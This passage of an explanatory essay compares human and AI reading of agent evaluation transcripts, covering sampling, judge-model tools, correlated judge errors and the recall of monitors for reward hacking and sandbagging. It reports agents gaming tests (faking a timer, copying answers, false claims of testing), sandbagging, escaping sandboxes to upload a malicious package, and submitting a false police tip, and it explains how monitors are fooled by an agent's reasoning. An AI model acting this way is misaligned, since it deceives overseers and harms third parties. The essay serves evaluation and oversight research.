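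The shares are lower bounds, because people checked only what the models flagged. They are also averages across several evaluated models, and a well-informed reader doesn't have to sample from all of them. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini produced all five cases of getting past the tests, in 498 attempts. Someone who already distrusted o4-mini and read 100 of its transcripts would have had about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one case.

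Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. Every model that CAISI ran on Cybench tried at least once to guess an answer, and none ever guessed correctly. In 2026, UK AISI reported that every model in a newer analysis of security tasks sometimes tried to cheat. In one case, a set-up mistake made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. At that rate, someone who reads 20 transcripts has about a 95% chance of seeing an attempt. So reading by hand is enough to show that current models try to cheat on such tasks, but comparing their rates takes far more transcripts than a person can reasonably read.

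### The weaknesses of human readers

Human readers get tired, remember striking cases better than typical ones, and disagree with each other. The comparison so far has ignored these problems by assuming a reader who never misses anything.

Fatigue probably makes people read their 300th transcript less carefully than their third, but none of these projects measured the decline. UK AISI also acknowledges that its readers lacked a tight protocol for recording whether a feature was present and how often, so their notes couldn't be used to count features.

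In the same study, one model, A1, gave up on a task with a mournful message that began "My dearest friend" and referred to its "most valiant and unrelenting efforts". Such a vivid anecdote is memorable, and might lead a reader to conclude that agents in general had become sentimental. But the judge model found emotional or idiomatic language in about 30% of A1's messages and no emotional language from any of the other eight models. Automated tools don't remove the temptation to focus on vivid anecdotes, though. Transluce's announcement of Docent prominently features GPT-4o's gibberish about "chestnut facts", which came from a search that returned ten examples of the agent going off track.

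Disagreement is harder to fix. Schwettmann says in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that people struggle to agree even on what counts as sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or tell them what they want to hear. Docent turns a loose description of such a behavior into a detailed written rule, which experts can criticize before a judge model applies it to every transcript. CAISI looked at borderline cases where its three reviewer models disagreed and rewrote the rules that turned out to be unclear. Written rules make the standard explicit and mostly uniform, but a judge model with a bad rule will repeat the same error thousands of times.

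### Conversations that nobody should read

In all of these studies, researchers could read any transcript they liked. Private chatbot conversations, which Anthropic built Clio to analyze, are different because many users would object to a stranger reading theirs. Without automated analysis, researchers might not study these conversations at all, so it hardly matters whether a person would have read them better.

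Clio's privacy protections weaken the argument from rare behaviors, because Clio discards small groups, where a one-in-1,000 case would be likely to show up. Most analysts also can't open the raw text to check whether a group's title is fair, so they have to trust the summaries more than Docent's users do.

Schwettmann describes another approach, in which researchers build realistic simulated users and measure how different models respond to them. The researchers can read those conversations freely, but must then show that the simulated users resemble real ones.

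### Who suspected what

The most serious objection to this view is that nearly all of these searches began from something a person already suspected. If so, models are counting what people discovered, and a team that stopped reading outputs itself would eventually run out of good questions.

| Search | What the team looked for | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI on security puzzles | Behaviors its readers had already noticed | How common they were |
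| Docent on InterCode | Any reason the agent got stuck | Software was missing |
| Docent on AgentHarm | Attempts to open files that didn't exist | An error message revealed the test |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Six kinds of behavior chosen beforehand | The worked examples included test tasks |
| CAISI on cheating | Known ways to cheat, plus "other" | Which tasks had loopholes, and which models used them |

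The objection holds for UK AISI. Its main scans followed up on what people had seen in the first reading, and even the check for emotional language tested a hunch about one model.

The objection is mostly wrong about InterCode, where the team asked an open question and got a specific answer it could act on. It is partly right about the leaderboard and CAISI. Both teams expected some cheating and chose their categories accordingly, but nobody at the leaderboard suspected the file of worked examples, or they wouldn't have spent $1,000 on those runs. CAISI also suggests having early versions of a scanner flag any successful solution that differs from the intended one, which requires no theory of how agents cheat. CAISI doesn't report whether the "other" category ever caught anything, which would have been the most direct test of the objection.

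The AgentHarm example doesn't fully support either side. Docent found the transcripts, and without its search the researchers would probably not have come across the message. But the researchers noticed the folder name and thought to change it, and the search alone would have left them with a list of missing files.

Kirgis and colleagues, who include staff from UK AISI and Transluce, also relied at the start on people, whose close reading of hundreds of logs produced a list of ways that scores can mislead. Their later search for faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline required less of an idea beforehand of what was wrong. They used the scores to find tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed relatively more often. They then asked judge models whether each answer deserved to pass, without revealing the official grade, and checked every task by hand. Another group had independently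 found many of the same faults, which is some evidence that they were real.

A useful search can start from something as vague as "this test may be broken", but people still chose what to pursue. After Docent grouped the reasons agents got stuck on InterCode, the researchers chose one of them, missing tools, to ask about. Meng and colleagues expected AI systems to take over this step eventually, with people providing guidance. The newer Docent Agent partly does so by drafting its own reading plan, but Transluce still advises users to tell it exactly what "failure" means in their transcripts.

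## The case for combining the two, and how combined workflows run

Many of the searches described so far mixed human and automated reading. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, people noticed that agents gave up, and GPT-4.1 then estimated how often. On InterCode, Docent grouped the obstacles and people chose which one to pursue. Supporters of a combined approach want teams to plan this division of labor. They care more about who reads first, who chooses what to read, and who checks the results than about whether a person or a model reads a given transcript.

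Supporters of combining the two methods argue that human readers and models have different limitations. Someone who reads thirty transcripts may discover that agents are refusing, but can't tell whether this happens in 5% of runs or 15%. A judge model can apply a definition of refusal to every transcript, but somebody has to supply that definition, so supporters want people to read some transcripts first.

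### A refusal scanner in seven steps

Dubois and colleagues, who include staff from UK AISI, CAISI and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, give the most detailed version of this approach for people who evaluate AI systems. CAISI says in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it contributed lessons from its search for cheating. The worked example uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from professional-level competitions. Agents attempted each puzzle ten times.

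| Step | In the Cybench example | Who reads what |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Find out whether anything makes the scores misleading | People study the task and the agent's set-up |
| 2. Organize the transcripts | Remove empty and incomplete runs | Software reads the run data |
| 3. Explore | Look for reasons behind low scores | People read some low-scoring runs, software searches for keywords, and people read what it finds |
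| 4. Refine the question | Ask whether refusals caused the failures | People go back to their notes |
| 5. Build a scanner | Define four kinds of response and try them on 10 transcripts, then 20 | A judge model reads whole transcripts, and people read its answers |
| 6. Validate the scanner | Compare its labels with a person's | A researcher and the judge model read the same sample |
| 7. Use the results | Count refusals for each model | The judge model reads the full set |

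In the example, scores were lower than the team expected. When the researchers opened some of the low-scoring runs, they found agents that declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They then ran the keyword search described earlier, which found only a few cases. When they reviewed the results by hand, they found that the search had missed others. A team that had begun with the search might well have accepted the low count and blamed the scores on a lack of skill.

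Reading also shaped the judge model that replaced the search. The researchers considered having it stop at the first refusal to save compute, but some models refuse at first and comply later, which is visible only in the whole transcript. In early trials, the judge model sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading it, so the researchers rewrote its prompt to make clear that the transcript was finished.

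In the validation step, the judge model's labels matched a researcher's 99% of the time. But the review also found cases the definitions had not anticipated, in which models abandoned a task and claimed that it was unsolvable or that the environment was broken. The team widened "indirect refusal" to include these, another instance of criteria drift, at step six of seven. The new definition is debatable, since an agent that mistakes a solvable puzzle for an unsolvable one hasn't refused in the ordinary sense. A researcher measuring how often safety training blocks an agent would probably want to count those cases separately.

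The pipeline is vague about how much people should read. Dubois and colleagues call manual reading essential and admit that it is "often tempting to rush or skip", but they set no minimum. The AI Security Institute, in its short summary, asks for at least a few samples. Dubois and colleagues also acknowledge that much of what evaluators know about these methods comes from informal experiments and anecdotes, and they call for studies that compare strategies. The seven steps therefore record what experienced evaluators do, and nobody has yet shown that this order works better than the alternatives.

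### Choosing which transcripts to open

Since nobody can read everything, a combined workflow depends heavily on how people choose. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, rank five methods from the most exploratory to the most targeted. Applied to the web-shop runs, they might work like this:

| How to choose | What it might find | Main weakness |
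|---|---|---|
| At random | The missing test program, because it is common | A small batch can miss rare cases |
| From each group of similar transcripts | A few runs of every broad type | The result depends on what the software treats as similar |
| By extreme values, such as length or number of tool calls | A pass after suspiciously few steps | An extreme value may have nothing to do with quality |
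| By a judge model's flags | More cases of copied answers, once someone has defined them | It favors problems that people already know about |
| By user complaints | Wrong prices for heavy parcels | Users don't report everything |

They advise starting near the top and moving down as the team learns what to look for.

Dubois and colleagues also suggest using scores to choose what to read. An evaluator can open runs that barely passed, tasks where repeated attempts gave very different results, or cases where an agent solved a hard task and failed an easy one. If an important group is small, people should read more of it than its share of the data. For example, mental health crises might make up 5% of a chatbot's conversations but matter far more than that percentage suggests.

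They also suggest reading only the start and end of some transcripts, or about five turns on either side of an interesting moment. This lets a reader cover more runs in the same time, but someone who read only the first and last few steps of the web-shop transcript could miss the admission in step 8.

### From 100 transcripts to 30

Husain and Shankar arrived at a similar order through their work with product teams, and their advice has since moved toward automation. In July 2025, they told teams in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* to review at least 100 transcripts as a rule of thumb. In that workflow, a language model could help group the reader's notes, but no agent suggested which failures to look for.

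The September 2026 revision of Husain and Shankar's *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (2025) describes a different routine, with a working pool of about 100 varied transcripts:

1. An agent groups the transcripts and picks a varied initial sample.
2. A person reads and annotates at least 30 of them without seeing any suggestions.
3. The agent searches the remaining transcripts for likely cases of the failures the person described.
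4. The person accepts or rejects each suggestion.
5. They repeat the last two steps until new transcripts stop adding failure types or changing the existing ones.

The person no longer has to read all 100 in sequence. It isn't entirely clear how much reading this saves, because another answer in *AI Evals* still recommends reviewing at least 100. Husain and Shankar still rule out delegating the first reading. They worry that if the reader sees the agent's guesses too early, the guesses "can bias your judgment", and the reader may miss failures that only someone who knows the product would recognize.

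The sampling formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how much more often a shorter first reading could miss a failure. If a failure occurs in one transcript out of ten, someone who reads 30 at random has a 96% chance of seeing it, so the shorter reading is enough. If it occurs in one out of 50, the chance is 45%, compared with 87% for someone who reads 100. An agent that searches only for failures the person has already described won't find one the person missed. The varied initial sample may help if the failure comes with an unusual kind of request.

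This is why Husain and Shankar want some random transcripts in every batch, so that readers can still come across failures that their current signals don't describe. In their 2025 answer on sampling, they called random review cumbersome because most transcripts contain no error, although they recommended it as a starting point in another answer. In the 2026 version of the sampling answer, they list random selection first but don't specify how many transcripts to pick this way. If a fifth of the other 70 were chosen at random, the chance of seeing the one-in-50 failure would rise from 45% to 59%, still well short of 87%.

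### The Error Discovery loop

*Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool called Error Discovery that turns this routine into a continuous loop. It is a "skill", a set of written instructions that a coding agent follows. In those instructions (ai-evals-course, *error-discovery*, 2026), the agent studies the data, builds a review page suited to it and selects the first samples before the person starts reading.

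In Shankar's demonstration, a small program monitors the file of the person's notes. When the person adds a note, the agent updates the failure taxonomy, checks earlier records for the same pattern and chooses what the person should read next, which may be similar cases or different failures. This borrows from active learning, a machine-learning technique in which a person labels the examples that the system selects as most useful for its next update.

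Suppose the person reaches the 25th web-shop transcript and writes, "Says it's tested, but the test program was never there." The analysis agent adds a failure type for untrue reports of testing and rechecks the first 24 transcripts. In some, the person may have noted only the missing program because the untrue claim hadn't seemed worth recording. The analysis agent proposes two of these as examples of the new type. The person accepts one and rejects the other after seeing that the agent in that transcript had run a different test.

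Criteria drift makes rechecking useful. Without rechecking, someone who forms a standard at the 25th transcript has to reread the earlier ones to apply it, and few people will do that.

The skill is only for interactive sessions, with a person at the screen. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, complain that evaluation tools often push teams toward generic measures and full automation before anyone has looked at the data. They don't report whether people who use the loop find more failures than people who just read 100 transcripts, though that would be fairly easy to test.

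Atla, a vendor of evaluation tools, has a model read runs before people do. In its *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* (2025), a judge model does the open coding by going through a run step by step and writing a free-form criticism of anything that looks wrong. Software groups the criticisms, and people then inspect the runs it flags.

Some of Atla's results support open coding. On about 50 failed runs of the customer-service test Tau-Bench, human annotators agreed closely on which steps were wrong, scoring 0.865 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When they had to choose from a fixed list of error types, agreement fell to 0.094. Atla's annotators also accepted 88.5% of the steps its judge model flagged, but only 64.3% of the criticisms the model wrote about those steps.

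Other results show the risk of letting a model choose which runs people read. Atla asked judge models to predict which runs had failed, and checked the predictions against the benchmark's recorded results. A model that read each run in one go caught 55% of the failures, and one that also had step-by-step notes caught 72%. Someone who opened only the runs flagged by the better version would have missed the other 28%. Newer models probably do better. Atla tuned its step-by-step judge to flag too much, because people can discard false alarms later but have no way to recover a step that nobody flagged.

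### Claims with links to the transcript

Another way to combine the two is to let software do most of the reading and make its claims easy to check. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) points out that coding agents analyzing transcripts may misread the data's format, make an unjustified assumption or pick examples that support a misleading conclusion, and that the finished report won't show it. The evidence is in the agent's log, where the important decisions can be hard to find among hundreds of lines.

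An analysis plan in Docent replaces that log with a short series of steps on a web page. Query steps select, count and combine data without a language model. Reading steps send the selected material to a judge model and show the full prompt next to a table of results. A coding agent writes the plan, and a person can review it before the judge model reads anything, then open the transcripts behind the results. Transluce's documentation explains how to make the model cite specific passages for its claims.

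Transluce demonstrates this with a search for cheating on SWE-rebench, a test of fixing real software problems. The search took about 15 minutes. Its first step selects 200 successful attempts, so anyone who reads the plan can see that it excludes failed ones. That makes sense for checking whether scores are too high, but it would give a poor estimate of how often agents try to cheat. A written report could easily fail to mention the exclusion.

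Transluce also advises against asking a model to confirm a hunch. A model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to report a difference whether or not one exists. It is safer to have the model measure something in each transcript separately, such as how long the agent spent exploring files, and have a researcher compare the results on a chart. Direct comparisons are still useful for suggesting hypotheses.

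Transect, UK AISI's tool for very long runs, applies a similar idea within a single transcript. Pilditch and colleagues built it partly in response to a problem they had warned about, unverifiable claims. They point out that an analyst chooses the judge model, the rubric and the unit of analysis, and that a series of reasonable choices can lead to a finding nobody else can reproduce. The judge model also produces more text that somebody has to check.

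A team using Transect first writes a configuration for a family of tests, including definitions of the categories it wants, and can consult subject experts about them. Software then extracts recorded events, such as messages from the human operator, while judge models label what the agent was doing. Transect places the events and labels on one timeline, numbered by the lead agent's outputs, and links each label to its source in the transcript.

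In the paper-writing run, the timeline showed a long opening stretch with almost no research activity apart from debugging. Many of the operator's messages also fell in this period. When the researchers read those turns, they found the agent sorting out permissions, resources and tools. The slow start may therefore reflect the test's set-up as much as the agent. This would have been hard to see from the activity labels alone.

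The timeline also shows how stable the labels are. Claude Opus 4.7 labeled each output five times, and all five labels agreed for about 82% of outputs. A grey strip marks the outputs whose labels differed. Pilditch and colleagues caution that consistent labels can still be wrong, since a model can make the same mistake five times.

Unlike Husain and Shankar's routine, Transect allows categories to exist before anyone has read the run, and people do most of their reading afterwards, guided by the timeline. This is hard to avoid for a run that would take months to read. But a team could, and probably should, read parts of one run before writing categories for the other runs in its family, given how much the Cybench researchers learned from a small number of transcripts.

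### What links and selections leave out

These tools don't require anyone to follow the links, which are useful only if someone does. Transluce lets users approve every reading step with one button or switch to automatic approval. Its quick-start guide also recommends a separate setting that lets the coding agent run scripts without asking permission. With that setting and automatic approval both on, a person can receive a finished report without having looked at the plan or any transcript.

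A reader who follows a link may also need to read what happened afterward. In the paper-writing run, one helper agent opened a review of the draft after being told to fix five major and four minor problems. The judge model classified this as responding to the review in all five of its passes. The link leads to where the helper opened the file, but someone would have to read the later edits to find out whether the helper fixed anything.

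Links also start from claims, so they give little help in finding what a tool failed to report. If three of the agents in the group of 31 web-shop runs titled "Test program not installed" had copied the answers, a person who checked only the cited passage in each run would confirm that the program was missing but learn nothing about the copying. Someone who read five of the runs in full, chosen at random, would have a 42% chance of coming across it. People who use these links would therefore benefit from sometimes reading beyond the cited passage.

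When a tool selects which outputs people read, problems in the rest can go unnoticed. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) collects agent runs that include cheating and deliberate underperformance. The team found its unprompted examples through unusual scores, keyword searches and manual review. People carefully reviewed 2,690 runs. METR believes the other 8,229 are harmless but hasn't checked them thoroughly, and it estimates that 6% of them, or roughly 490, are mislabeled. It sensibly reports its monitoring results only for the reviewed runs. A team that assumed every unflagged run was harmless would overlook the mislabeled ones.

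Supporters of combined workflows have three main replies. One is that random sampling gives every transcript some chance of being read by a person, however the tool rates it. For the reasons given in the previous section, sampling is likely to reveal blind spots that affect many runs but unlikely to reveal rare ones.

Reading transcripts before seeing suggestions keeps those suggestions from influencing what the reader counts as a failure. But in Husain and Shankar's routine, an agent selects even the first 30 transcripts, so it still influences what the reader sees. Including some random transcripts in the first batch would mostly fix this with little extra work.

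The third reply is to give the judge model an "other" category and ask it to explain each use, as Dubois and colleagues recommend. This can bring up cases that nobody anticipated. Their own refusal scanner had no such category, and the researchers found the abandoned tasks when they reviewed the validation results. But "other" catches only what fits none of the named categories. Transect had such a label, but it couldn't help with hypotheses that the agent may have formed in passing. An "other" category wouldn't help with the web-shop run either if the judge model had to choose one label, since "broken set-up" describes that run accurately.

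## Do analysis models miss what a human reader would catch?

A researcher who reads only a tool's report will overlook the kinds of cases the tool consistently misses, and these gaps can mislead more than random misses do. If a judge model randomly misses a quarter of the copied answers, the count will be too low, but the researcher will still learn that agents copy answers.

A tool can miss a behavior because its instructions don't cover it, because it lacks context the researcher has, or because it shares the habits of the model it is analyzing and so treats odd behavior as normal. The first two problems would affect a human assistant with a narrow checklist and no background almost as badly, but the third is a particular problem when language models analyze each other's outputs.

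### Behaviors nobody asked about

METR's MALT dataset focuses on cheating and deliberate underperformance, which METR calls reward hacking and sandbagging. While labeling transcripts, METR's reviewers also found agents that hardcoded answers to known problems or showed signs of knowing they were in a test, so the team added labels for these. The dataset has 34 unprompted examples of such miscellaneous behavior. A monitor (a judge model that watches for misbehavior) could easily have missed them if it had been prompted to look only for sandbagging.

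So people do notice things outside their instructions. But METR's reviewers were free to propose a new label, and a judge model with the same freedom might have found the same runs. METR's monitors had one prompt for reward hacking and another for sandbagging, so their results don't show whether it would have.

### Knowledge from outside the transcript

In one MALT run, an agent had to train a model to 90% accuracy and gave up. It wrote that it had tried different designs and training techniques and kept hitting time limits. The agent had used only about half of its token allowance, and METR knew that people and other models had completed the task. A reader who knew neither fact would probably accept the excuse as an honest report on a hard task.

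Researchers can often fix this by putting what they know into the judge model's prompt, as CAISI did when it searched for cheating and included the intended solutions. Extra context doesn't always help, though. When METR told its sandbagging monitors which model had produced each transcript, they performed no better.

A single transcript may not contain enough evidence for either a human or a model to detect some behaviors. An agent that sandbags skillfully would look like a weaker agent, and METR suspects that catching it would require comparing its results across many tasks. A person reading runs one at a time has no advantage over a judge model here, and software may do better because it can compare thousands of runs.

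### Language models that make the same mistakes

If the web-shop agent and the judge model both learned from similar code that pasting in expected values is a normal way to make a test pass, the judge might not flag the agent for doing it. A second judge helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Two judges that each miss 20% of cases will both miss only 4% if their mistakes are independent, but still 20% if they always miss the same cases. In that situation, the second judge gives researchers more confidence in the results without catching any more cases.

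Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They used answers from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Agreement if wrong answers were random | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 13% | 42% |
| Helm | 71 | 33% | 60% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Those questions made up about a fifth of the test.

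Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict, however, because multiple-choice questions often have one wrong answer that is more tempting than the rest, and people choose it too. If the answer key contains a mistake, accurate models will also agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong, which could explain part of the higher agreement among better models. The leaderboards contain no human answers, so these figures can't show whether a person would have avoided the errors that models share.

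A smaller test in the same paper does include human judgments. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs by hand. When one model's rating was higher than the human's, other models' ratings tended to be higher too. The correlation was about 0.65 for two typical models from different companies. This task is closer to what a judge model does, but the human ratings are a weak standard. If the human rater was too harsh on a résumé, every model would appear too generous on it, and their "errors" would correlate even if the models had nothing in common.

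Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether similar models judge each other more kindly. They first needed a measure of similarity that doesn't reward two models simply for both being accurate. Theirs is called CAPA, and it has the form

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer, based on the probability each assigns to every option. Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their mistakes were independent. If each model answers 90% of four-option questions correctly, chance agreement is about 81.3%, because both would be right on 81% of questions and would pick the same wrong answer on about 0.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is about 0.46. κ is 0 when two models agree no more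 than chance would predict, and 1 when they always give the same answer.

Nine judge models then marked answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher it tended to score, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation is harmless, because an accurate judge resembles other accurate models and should give them high scores. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave the smaller Qwen2.5-7B a score of 71% and Llama-3.1-70B 67%, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate.

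Kim and colleagues found a related bias. Each of their judge models overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers correct when it would have given them too. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked right answers wrong on questions it would have missed. A researcher who keeps the same judge model while the agents improve may therefore underestimate their progress.

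How far these results apply to transcripts depends on what the judge has to decide. In both studies, the judges had to rely on what they already knew. If a judge model has to decide whether an agent opened a certain file, it can find the evidence in the transcript, so shared gaps in knowledge matter less. They matter more when it has to decide whether a step was sensible or a solution to a hard problem was correct.

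The models in both studies are also old now. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If that has continued, current judges' mistakes are even more alike than those of the judges in these studies. But current judges also make fewer mistakes, so any two of them may well miss fewer of the same cases.

### 841 errors in 148 transcripts

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested judge models directly on transcripts of 148 runs in which agents either searched for information or repaired software. Four people with experience in software engineering and debugging marked the type and location of every error they found. They found 841, or between five and six per transcript.

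The judge models did badly. The best of the eight, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a joint accuracy (getting both the type and the location right) of 18% on the search transcripts and 5% on the software transcripts, or about 11% overall. Three other models couldn't fit the software transcripts into their input. All the models tended to do worse on longer transcripts.

Some kinds of error were much harder to detect than others. The F1 scores below combine recall with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

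| Type of error | Most models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of earlier information or instructions | 0.00 | 0.18 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Coordinating parts of the task badly | 0.00–0.08 | 0.47 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Choosing the wrong tool | 0.00–0.08 | 0.53 (o3) |
| Finding poor or irrelevant information | Under 0.30 | 0.53 (a Gemini 2.5 model) |
| Drifting from the goal | From under 0.05 to 0.41 | 0.70 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
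| Making unsupported statements | 0.14 and up | 0.59 |

To catch the hardest errors, a reader often has to connect two distant parts of a transcript. In one run, an agent was instructed not to print more than 500 characters, and it later printed an entire summary of a code repository. The line of code that did this looks unremarkable to anyone who has forgotten the limit. To catch other errors, a reader has to compare what an agent says with what it does. One agent wrote that it would call its search helper, but its code only printed the request on the screen, so the helper never received it. A researcher who saw a summary based on the agent's stated plan would believe the search had taken place.

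These results are mixed evidence on whether models share the same mistakes. Nearly every model scored zero at detecting when earlier information had been lost track of, which suggests a shared blind spot. But on several other error types, a different model was clearly best, so a second judge from another company would have caught errors that the first one missed. Several of the types have few examples, so the individual scores are unreliable.

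The judges also rated each transcript as a whole, and these overall ratings hid much of the problem. On the software transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with the human ones, even though its joint accuracy was only 5%. There were only about 30 of these transcripts, and on the search transcripts the correlation was 0.46. Still, a judge can be useful for ranking runs but nearly useless for explaining what went wrong in them, and someone who validated this one by comparing overall ratings could have concluded that it was reading carefully.

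The human labels have limits too, because the annotators can't have read everything. An average search transcript has about 287,000 tokens. At 0.75 words a token and 250 words a minute, reading one in full would take over 14 hours, but the annotators took 30 to 40 minutes. Much of a raw log is probably repetition and bookkeeping that an experienced person can skip, and the annotators agreed well with each other on a separate set of transcripts. Still, if a judge model correctly reported an error that they had skipped over, TRAIL would have counted it as a false alarm.

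The models in TRAIL date from the first half of 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. Which errors are easy or hard to catch might have changed less. Deshpande and colleagues found that o3's F1 score for error types rose slightly with more reasoning effort, from 0.26 to 0.30, so some of its weakness probably came from too little reasoning, and newer models can do more.

### Catching cheating and deliberate failure

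METR gave its monitors the easier task of judging whether a whole run contained reward hacking or sandbagging. The monitor read each transcript in pieces, with the opening messages repeated each time to provide the task description. It then gave a score from 0 to 10 and a reason.

The best monitors ranked a randomly chosen reward-hacking run above a randomly chosen harmless one 96% of the time, and did the same for sandbagging runs 91% of the time. METR estimated that its staff could cope with a false-alarm rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors flagged 87% of reward-hacking runs and 78% of sandbagging runs.

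If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contained reward hacking, such a monitor would find 87 of them, miss 13 and wrongly flag 495 others. That is a good result for someone who wants to know whether agents cheat, but a poor one for someone who has to certify that none of them did.

Analysis models sometimes miss obvious cheating. One agent had to make a program run faster, and a script scored it on the program's running time. The agent replaced the computer's clock function with one that ran a thousand times too slowly, so a one-second run would appear to take a millisecond. In a code comment, the agent called this a "performance trick". The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a cheating score of 0. In its explanation, it praised the agent's legitimate improvements and specifically denied that the agent had tampered with timers.

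None of the three explanations at the start of this section fits this miss very well. The monitor's prompt was about cheating, and its input included the evidence. It may have classified the trick as harmless, as the agent did, but o4-mini was a small model and may have overlooked two lines of code. For a researcher, the monitor's written explanation is more misleading than its score. A zero alone might prompt someone to check, but a statement that nobody touched the timers sounds as if the monitor had already checked.

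METR thinks better prompts and more capable monitors would fix many such failures. It used the same prompt for every model and spent little effort improving it. GPT-5, the best monitor at the time, is now well behind the strongest models, which would probably have higher recall on the same transcripts.

However, recall may be lower than these numbers suggest for subtler behavior. METR found its natural examples of reward hacking through signals such as odd scores and keywords, so the dataset could be missing hacks with normal-looking scores and no suspicious words. Failing to catch those hacks would not lower the monitors' measured recall. METR also looked for natural sandbagging but found none of the severe kinds, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag. Many of the resulting examples are obvious.

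### When the agent's reasoning misleads the reader

Monitors often read the reasoning that an agent writes before it acts. In METR's tests, hiding this reasoning made little difference to how well monitors detected reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the agent's code. But monitors became noticeably worse at detecting sandbagging, because an agent may mention its intention to fail only in its reasoning. Rewriting the reasoning to make it vague, shorter or partly in other languages had little effect.

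A more recent case shows a drawback of relying on this text. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and real systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't.

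Anthropic then tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught them reliably. A newer type of monitor, which checks the model's reasoning after a run, caught all of them except the Mythos 5 incident. It would have missed that one because it relied on the model's statement that everything was simulated.

Shared training can't fully explain why these two similar models made the same mistake. Anthropic also showed individual tool results from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the text that came before them. These copies had exactly the same training as the model that made the mistake, yet they were much more likely to take the results as evidence of a real system. The earlier text, including the model's own arguments, must have made a large difference.

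This suggests a fairly easy precaution: run a monitor twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once with only its actions and their results. A person should read the transcript where the two answers differ. The monitor would be better at finding stated intentions to fail when it sees the reasoning, but also easier to persuade that suspicious actions are harmless.

In their first, hurried reading, the researchers in this case accepted much the same story as the monitor. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to believe its targets were part of the exercise. By September, the company had concluded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. The researchers changed their view partly because they read more closely, but also because they reran the model from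 points in the transcript with altered evidence and examined its internal activity.

### Found after two months, or seven

The same investigation at first missed an incident because the transcripts containing it weren't scanned. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts from exercises in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. To save time, it relied on an AI agent's search, which left out a set of transcripts from exercises that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while assembling files for METR's independent investigation. It then scanned the missing set and found a fourth incident, from January.

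A better judge model would not have helped, because the judge never received these transcripts. A researcher who read a fully accurate report on the 141,000 would still have counted three incidents instead of four. Preparations for an outside review revealed the gap about seven months after the event.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding the known incidents is a sensible but weak check, because Anthropic designed the scan after it knew what they looked like. People could not have done this work instead, since reading all 481 million transcripts at one minute each would take one person around 4,000 working years.

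Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published a month later, describes less severe actions on real websites. In one case, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it reached a police form for tips about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented witness account. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the company found the tip in its own test logs 72 days later, on September 28. It is unclear from that account whether a person or a scanner found it. The police hadn't noticed the tip either, because their notification email had gone to spam.

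Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates Anthropic's report to the police to October 7 or 8, depending on the source. So the company took ten weeks to find the transcript and little more than a week to report it.

Almost anyone who opened this transcript would have seen the problem. A judge model might have too, if someone had asked it whether the agent had deceived a third party. But if its rubric had been the agent's own instructions, it could reasonably have passed the run, because those instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

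The wide scan in September could also have passed over the tip correctly, because it was meant to find incidents as serious as the break-ins, and Anthropic considers the tip significantly less severe. The September assessment reported no other incidents of that severity, but a reader might easily remember only that there were no other incidents.

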